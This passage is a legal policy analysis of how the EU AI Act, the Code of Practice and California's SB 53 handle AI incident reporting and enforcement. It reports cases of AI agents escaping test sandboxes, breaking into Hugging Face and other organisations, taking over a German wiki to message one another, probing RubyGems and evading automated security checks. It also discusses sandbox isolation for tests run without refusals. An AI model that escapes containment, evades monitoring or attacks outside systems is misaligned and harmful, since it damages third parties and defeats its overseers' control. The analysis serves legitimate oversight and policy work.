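None of the ten items in SB 53's list mentions isolating tests. The closest is the tenth, which covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A test inside the company is arguably internal use, but the developer still chooses how to manage the risk.

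A completely isolated model can't download ordinary software, so it may fail tasks it could otherwise solve, or it may detect that it is being tested. Cedar could copy the necessary software to a server inside the sandbox, use only fake passwords, and monitor the network from a separate machine that the model can't reach. Before Cedar tests the version without refusals, its security staff should spend several days trying to break out of the sandbox.

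## Reporting incidents, including those that happen during testing

If a model escapes its sandbox despite these precautions, Cedar has to work out which authorities it must tell and how quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The reporting rules in the EU and California are poorly suited to those events, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules applied.

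### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay". Providers must send the report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. The Act does not set these providers a deadline in days.

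Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough for an incident to count under the EU AI Act, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Act covers only harm that has already happened. Its list of four harms omits cyberattacks, so under the Act alone a break-in counts only if it leads to one of those harms.

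### The Code's deadlines

Measure 9.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets fixed deadlines for a signatory's first incident report, depending on what the model's involvement in the incident led to.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the escape or theft of weights | 5 days |
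| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report. The Code excuses a late report only in exceptional circumstances. The deadlines appear to be in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere.

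One event can trigger several reporting deadlines. Suppose Cedar learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to attack a power company, and that a patient on a home ventilator died in the blackout. Cedar has until 6 March to report the breach and until 11 March to report the death. The two-day deadline of 3 March applies only if the disruption was both serious and irreversible, and engineers may have restored the power within hours. Cedar should probably file by 3 March anyway, because it can't know on the first day how long the damage will last.

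The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cyber breaches covers more than the Act's definition of a serious incident. The better view is that a serious breach is reportable even if it harms nobody's health, property or rights, because the drafters gave cyber breaches their own deadline and signatories agreed to read the Code in light of its aim of limiting systemic risk. A signatory could argue that a harmless breach is not a serious incident and triggers no deadline, since the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Under that reading, however, the five-day deadline would rarely apply.

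In the first report, the signatory gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the signatory's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It also notes anything it doesn't yet know. It must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

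The final report must also contain a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any failure or circumvention of the company's mitigations. If the criminals in the example jailbroke Cedar's model, Cedar has to explain how they got past the refusals and the screening program. The AI Office can compare that explanation with the safeguard tests in Cedar's Model Report. Cedar must also include any related pattern from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone doesn't require an incident report, but a signatory may have to review its framework or update its Model Report because of one.

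The drafters expected evidence to be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories must track relevant information beforehand and keep it for at least five years. Signatories must also check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and business customers how to report problems.

Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal, the Commission repeated this when it published a reporting template in November 2025. Providers that have not signed the Code have only the phrase "without undue delay" as guidance.

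### Critical safety incidents in California

California's law covers a narrower set of events. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

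Every frontier developer, including a small one like Birch, must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that fit one of the four descriptions. If Cedar's staff noticed a user planning to poison someone the next day, SB 53 would not require them to call the police, although they should. In the blackout example, Cedar would probably have nothing to report to Cal OES, because only one person died, criminals directed the attack, and nobody accessed or altered the weights.

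The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Legislature did not require a root-cause analysis or regular updates, though a developer may amend its report. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send developers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

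### The breaches of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data sets. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the models' full ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack without outside help, several days before OpenAI traced it to the test. Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July. OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

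OpenAI later wrote that the main driver was a research model it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, also took part.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. Less is public about when Anthropic discovered this, but it must have known by then.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
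| Latest date on which the company became aware | 20 July | 30 July |
| First report under the Code's five-day rule | 25 July | 4 August |
| Report under California's 15-day rule | 4 August | 14 August |

These are the latest possible deadlines, assuming each rule applied. Anthropic's were presumably earlier, because it would have needed time to investigate and write its announcement. If OpenAI filed its first report on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved, the first update was due on 22 August.

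OpenAI's reporting deadlines also depend on what it knew before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Those signs could not trigger the deadline for an attack that had not yet happened. But if one of the earlier break-outs was itself a serious breach, its own five-day deadline ran from the day OpenAI became aware of it.

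The Code has no rule that treats a signatory as aware of an incident it should have noticed, so a signatory that reads its logs carelessly gets more time to report than one that reads them well. The duty to track incidents is supposed to prevent this, but a signatory that breaches that duty has still not missed a reporting deadline.

### Whether California's rule covered the Hugging Face breach

The attack caused no deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for that kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a few days after OpenAI's announcement, and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report.

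They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information. Another interpretation is that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

In August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle it, because the statute covers a model that deceives, for example by presenting false credentials, and not one that only avoids detection. A court would have to decide how much of the agents' conduct was deceptive.

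The California law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If Cedar's researchers tempted a model to lie to its monitoring system and it did, Cedar would not have to report it. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena think the test arguably fell outside the exclusion.

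The last condition, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the statute. One could argue that the condition is met because OpenAI's agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded the developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the Legislature listed. But the statute also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a software platform doesn't by itself show that harm on that scale has become materially more likely.

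The state also concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That was a defensible reading of the statute, and it shows how poorly the definition works. A developer has to decide whether an event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk before reporting it, but officials need the report in order to make that judgment. As Arnold and Llerena note, New York and Illinois have copied the definition, so their laws have the same gap.

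Much less is known about the Anthropic breaches, but nothing public suggests that they injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. They too would be reportable in California only if the models had deceived Anthropic in the way the fourth category describes.

### Whether the European definition covered it

The Hugging Face breach easily fits the Code's five-day category, if we ignore for now that the main model was unreleased. An AI model carried out a cyberattack on another company, and the Code gives cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

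The incident is harder to fit into the Act's own definition of a serious incident. It would most likely qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. In October Euronews reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the agents obtained those customers' personal data, there is a good argument that a serious incident occurred even on the strictest reading of the definition.

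OpenAI had removed the filters itself, and the agents circumvented the isolation that was supposed to make this safe. A useful root-cause analysis would therefore have to explain why OpenAI relied so heavily on one protection, as well as how that protection failed.

### What the authorities received

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The filing date does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check it against 25 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were describing direct contacts, which may not have included formal incident reports. There appears to be no public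 confirmation that Anthropic filed one.

Two other cases from the spring became public only in September, and both show how uncertain the threshold is. In the first, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, and found that some agents had tried to get round their restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws.

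News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. Reuters reported on 7 September that it had, in a story CNA carried as *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that it had not. Both seem to rely on the same remarks by Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson. Infobae quotes him discussing the wiki and then confirming that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but he did not name the incident in that sentence. Reuters' reading is more natural, but he could have meant the report on Hugging Face.

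Even if OpenAI reported the wiki case, it is unclear which deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's categories obviously fits. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters had established that its leadership knew about it weeks earlier. If taking over someone else's website counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline had passed well before the company said anything in public.

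The other case involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The one incident OpenAI clearly reported is also the gravest, which would fit that interpretation.

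No public record shows that either company reported its July breaches to Cal OES. Either may still have done so, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law and companies can report more than the law requires. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not say which ones.

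Cal OES is not required to publish anything about individual cases. From 1 January 2027, it must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the state still holds that the Hugging Face breach was not such an incident, the report does not have to include it.

### Models that escape before release

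Even if the harm was serious enough, the AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer has not released. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission and outside lawyers disagree about this. The question became pressing when the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Euronews, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

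Several provisions favour the companies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company becomes a "provider" only by placing a model on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concluded from Article 2(8) that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

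Other provisions support the Commission's position. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen long before release. The legislators therefore intended some duties to begin before release.

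The two sets of provisions are hard to reconcile. One could read Article 55(1)(b) as applying retrospectively to the development of models that have reached the market, or as applying to any model on its way to the market. Even on the second reading, the Commission would have trouble applying it to OpenAI's research model, because the company described the model as internal-only, which would mean it was not on its way to the market.

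Bot Mutiny quotes a third theory, which an unnamed Commission official gave to Euronews. The official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, rejects this view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

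The Commission argues fairly convincingly that the exclusion in Article 2(8) has limits. Breaking into a third party's database is not part of a test, even if the model does it during one. Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which suggests that the legislators wanted to exempt work that stays in the laboratory. But that exception concerns planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan to test the model in real-world conditions.

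Scannell's objection is stronger on the next step. Even if the exclusion no longer protects the company, the Commission needs a provision that imposes a duty, and Article 55 binds providers of models on the market. OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with a model when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and affecting the EU market does not amount to placing a model on it.

The Commission would do better to rely on the released models. OpenAI is already a provider of models with systemic risk, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. If that model was on the EU market by 11 July, OpenAI was no longer testing it before market placement and could not use the exclusion for the model's part in the incident. The same reasoning applies to any of the three Anthropic breaches that involved a Claude model customers could already use.

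Companies that have signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have arguably promised to report incidents that happen before a model is released, whether or not the Act requires it. Signatories recognise that managing systemic risk includes development before a model reaches the market, and Commitment 9 extends incident reporting to "the entire model lifecycle". But the Code exists to help companies show compliance with the Act. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, a signatory that breaks this promise has broken only a voluntary commitment. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, would have no duty or commitment to report an escape.

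If Scannell is right, a developer has the fewest reporting duties when an accident is most likely, because that is when it tests its newest models with their safeguards off. That is a strong reason to change the law but a weaker reason to interpret it beyond its wording, since a company should be able to tell from the text whether it risks a large fine. The exclusion also lets researchers experiment without involving regulators in every failed test. The EU could preserve that freedom by amending Article 2(8) so that it no longer covers what a model does to computers outside its developer's control.

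California's SB 53 can apply before a model is released, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and the definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on release. SB 53 plainly covers OpenAI's research model if it passed the compute threshold, but it does not cover an attack that injures nobody. The Code does cover such an attack, though it may not cover the research model.

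### What a wider rule should cover

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not done. By September, Pho reported, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. Ziosi (2026), who supports SB 53's general approach, lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government among the things California still has to ensure, in *Trust but Verify*.

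Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if they harm nobody. More generally, they would base the duty to report on how much officials can learn from an event. Developers would report model behavior that was unexpected, showed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or revealed a security failure. They argue that the law can cover many kinds of event if each report takes little work.

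OpenAI's August 2026 request for monitoring during training and evaluation is narrower. In the passage Engadget quotes, developers would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach well but might not cover the German wiki, where the agents mostly used pages anyone could read. The passage includes no duty to report what the monitoring finds. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed further cases, according to Euractiv.

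The main objection to a broad rule is that it would produce too many reports. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If Cedar ran 100,000 tests a week and its monitoring flagged one in a thousand as an attempt to bypass a restriction, it would have 100 incidents a week to report. Cal OES would learn little from most of them and might overlook an important one.

California could avoid this by basing its reporting rules on where an event happens. If a model reaches a computer outside the company without permission, the developer should report it within days, regardless of the damage. Attempts that fail or stay inside the company could go into the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers already send to Cal OES, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters. If a full report would interfere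 with containing an incident, they would accept a brief notice first and the details later.

They also want authorities to share the reports they receive. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU under suitable agreements. That could matter to American officials, because the AI Office has a report on an attack that began at a San Francisco company, and Cal OES may not have one.

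Better definitions will not help when a developer fails to notice an incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, brought the wiki and RubyGems cases to public attention. According to Bot Mutiny, the EU's scientific advisers have also warned that many incidents may go unreported. KQED points out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others doesn't mean their models have never escaped. Both regimes count their deadlines from the day the developer becomes aware of or discovers an incident. Legislators could also count them from the day an outsider sends the developer credible evidence, so that a company could not gain time by leaving the message unread.

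## How authorities check compliance and enforce the rules

The AI Office can question and fine a developer, test its model, and ask it to take the model off the European market. SB 53 gives California officials much less power. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty after a violation, and Cal OES mostly receives and passes on reports. In both places, an inquiry can begin only after somebody notices a problem, and in 2026 outsiders sometimes noticed problems before the developer told anyone.

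### How the AI Office learns of a problem

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the duties of model providers. The Commission leaves this work to its AI Office, which does much of it informally. On its help site for the Act, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". In these dialogues, its staff discuss risk assessment and mitigation with a provider. The Commission planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough. Dialogue is faster than a legal procedure and may get franker answers, but the public cannot tell whether the AI Office asked for better testing or whether the company agreed.

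The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the Commission to take formal action by issuing an alert. The panel adopts an alert by simple majority and must identify the provider and give its facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can respond by designating the model as having systemic risk, requesting information, evaluating the model or requesting measures. If the panel lacks facts, one-third of its members (20 experts) can authorise a request for information. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether humans can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves, as the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records.

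Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes separate channels for insiders and business customers. Employees, contractors and others who work with a provider can use the Whistleblower Tool, which has a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain under Article 89(2) if it suspects the provider has broken its duties, including those on risk evaluation and cybersecurity. The company has to sign the complaint, so a small firm that depends on the model may prefer to stay silent.

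The general complaints tool is open to everyone but does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. An independent researcher who finds that a model's safeguards fail can therefore write to the AI Office, but has no formal complaints procedure to use. This is a poor arrangement, because outside researchers brought the German wiki and RubyGems cases to public attention. The Commission could improve it by letting anyone submit evidence about a model with systemic risk and promising a reply within a fixed time.

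### From questions to testing the model

Suppose an engineer at Cedar reports through the Whistleblower Tool that the company spent only six business days testing its newest model for hacking skills. Cedar's Model Report gives a score of 44%, below the 50% at which Cedar places a model in the danger tier. Under Article 91, the AI Office can request the test logs, the team's schedule and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It may start a structured dialogue before making the request. According to the text in the legal database Better Regulation, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

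If Cedar's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how much access to a model the European Commission can require. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. For example, Cedar would break this rule if it offered an interface so slow that 200 hacking tasks took three months.

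The Commission can also require a provider to turn off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, so that the provider doesn't obtain the official test tasks. Signatories of the Code promise something similar to their outside evaluators, but the signatories choose those evaluators and negotiate their access, whereas the Commission decides both under Article 92.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. Before it appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because few organisations can test these models well and many of them have worked with the developers. METR, for example, relied on free credits from OpenAI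 for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The regulation does not automatically exclude such a group, but the Commission would have to consider the connection if it wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model soon afterwards. The provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

Suppose the official evaluators take 20 business days, use better tools than Cedar's team did, and find that the model solves 58% of the tasks. That result would mean Cedar should have treated the model as having reached the tier and tested its safeguards much more thoroughly before release. The AI Office would no longer have to argue about whether six days were enough, because it would have its own result.

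### Measures and fines

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal and recall have nearly the same effect when the model runs on the provider's servers. If the model's weights are public, the provider can stop offering the download but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

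Before using Article 93, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can then make those commitments binding. For example, Cedar might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers and to repeat its safeguard tests within a month. Both sides would often prefer this because the public is protected sooner and Cedar avoids a long dispute.

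The Act lets the Commission "request" these measures, but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A provider would very probably challenge such an order in court. It could argue that an implementing regulation may only fill in the details of the Act, and that Article 93 refers to requests, not orders.

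The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for a provider that breaks its substantive duties and for one that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly. Cedar could therefore face the same maximum fine for lying about the six days as for testing too briefly.

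The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the documents the findings are based on. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the remaining file if they agree to keep it confidential. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance if the company gave misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

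It has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts the period. If Cedar skipped a required evaluation in March 2027, the time limit would expire in March 2032. If the AI Office sent a request for information about it in January 2031, the limit would move to January 2036. Further requests could not extend the limit beyond March 2037, ten years after the infringement, though any time spent in court would be added. If an infringement is continuing, the five years start when the conduct ends.

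### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used Article 91 three weeks after its powers took effect, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on the legal platform Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* both reported the requests on 26 August. Euractiv's report came after the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its powers that week. Mätzler's date fits both reports.

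Lawyers also differ on whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes the August requests to model providers as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. A request in the form of a decision is stricter.

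No published Commission document appears to settle directly whether the requests were binding, but the Act's wording suggests they were. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request under Article 91 as a ground for a fine and makes no exception for simple requests. According to Euractiv, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and the company faces a fine if it still does not reply. On this reading, a provider that ignored the first request would have broken its duty but would probably have received another chance.

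The safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, including how companies stop humans or AI systems from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- outside evaluation, including how much access evaluators get and what the company does with their recommendations;
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

A separate set of questions concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had received the copyright questions alone, whereas Borak gave more than 30 as the total for both sets. On 9 October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Borak's total is more plausible because it roughly matches the sum of her figures.

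The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its safety requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received one, because the AI Office was already in close dialogue with some. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. Formal requests matter more for developers outside the Code, such as DeepSeek, because they have not promised the AI Office a Model Report.

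The Commission enclosed guidance with its requests on how companies should carry out external evaluations, so providers learned what the AI Office expects of them before it had found any of them in breach. Virkkunen explained that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time.

Meanwhile, the Commission's public tone hardened. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. A month later Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

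ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was still analysing their replies on 9 November. On 6 November, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

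In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As far as was publicly known in late November, the Commission was still at the first stage, gathering information. Virkkunen said investigations were also possible but did not announce one.

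Several organisations want faster enforcement. Uuk summarises an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urge EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

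Spending three months on questions is defensible for a new authority, particularly since its legal case over unreleased models is uncertain. If a court annulled a badly prepared decision, that would weaken later ones. However, the Commission already had good reason to evaluate at least one released model itself. Asking a company how many incidents it has had has limited use if, as Virkkunen said, the company does not always know.

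### Whether the AI Office can test models itself

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them worked on safety, the Office would have 78 safety staff for about ten leading developers, or fewer than eight per developer.

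Suppose a full evaluation of one model across the Code's four specified risks takes 20 people one month. Evaluating one model from each of ten companies would then take 200 person-months, or about 17 people working for a year. The AI Office could manage that, but it would occupy a large part of the safety team. If each company released four models a year, evaluating all of them would take about 67 people working full time and leave almost nobody to read Model Reports or follow up on incidents. The Office therefore has to choose which models to test, and should choose partly at random so that no company can count on being left out.

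The European Commission can get help from others. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026 and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The Commission has also put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, part of which covers evaluating agents. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

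The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises and interview people there when it supervises a finished AI system built by the model's own provider, according to Mondaq. It lacks this power over models, where it relies on requests and on evaluating the model. If Cedar sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office might learn a good deal about Cedar's testing while inspecting the chatbot, though it would need to show that the inspection concerned the chatbot.

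### What California's officials can do

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so harmed users and competitors cannot claim it.

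The statute does not explain how to count violations. Suppose Cedar promises 20 business days of testing in its framework, allows only six for each of four models, and claims each time that it followed the framework. A court might find four breaches of the framework and four misleading statements, with a maximum total penalty of $8 million. Cedar would argue that it made one decision to shorten its tests and so committed one violation.

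SB 53 does not give the Attorney General a right to test models or a specific power to demand documents before suing. The office does have general investigative powers, and it can obtain evidence from the company once it has sued. The penalty provision also does not allow a court to stop a release. This may be partly why the state's November complaint against OpenAI invokes older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks an injunction and abatement as well as penalties.

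The Legislature expressly preserved such remedies by making SB 53's duties additional to those under other laws. The unfair-competition law carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each consumer or each misleading message. If a company misled 100,000 customers about its safeguards, the theoretical maximum could reach $250 million. A company may therefore face larger penalties under the unfair-competition law than under SB 53.

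Cal OES cannot fine anyone. Its annual reports on incidents begin in 2027, and from then the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymized report on what employees have disclosed. Because there are only a handful of large developers, removing names may not conceal who is involved, so the two offices may leave out useful details.

The state has no inspectors, so employees may well be its best source of information. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish disclosures by these employees to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and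 substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

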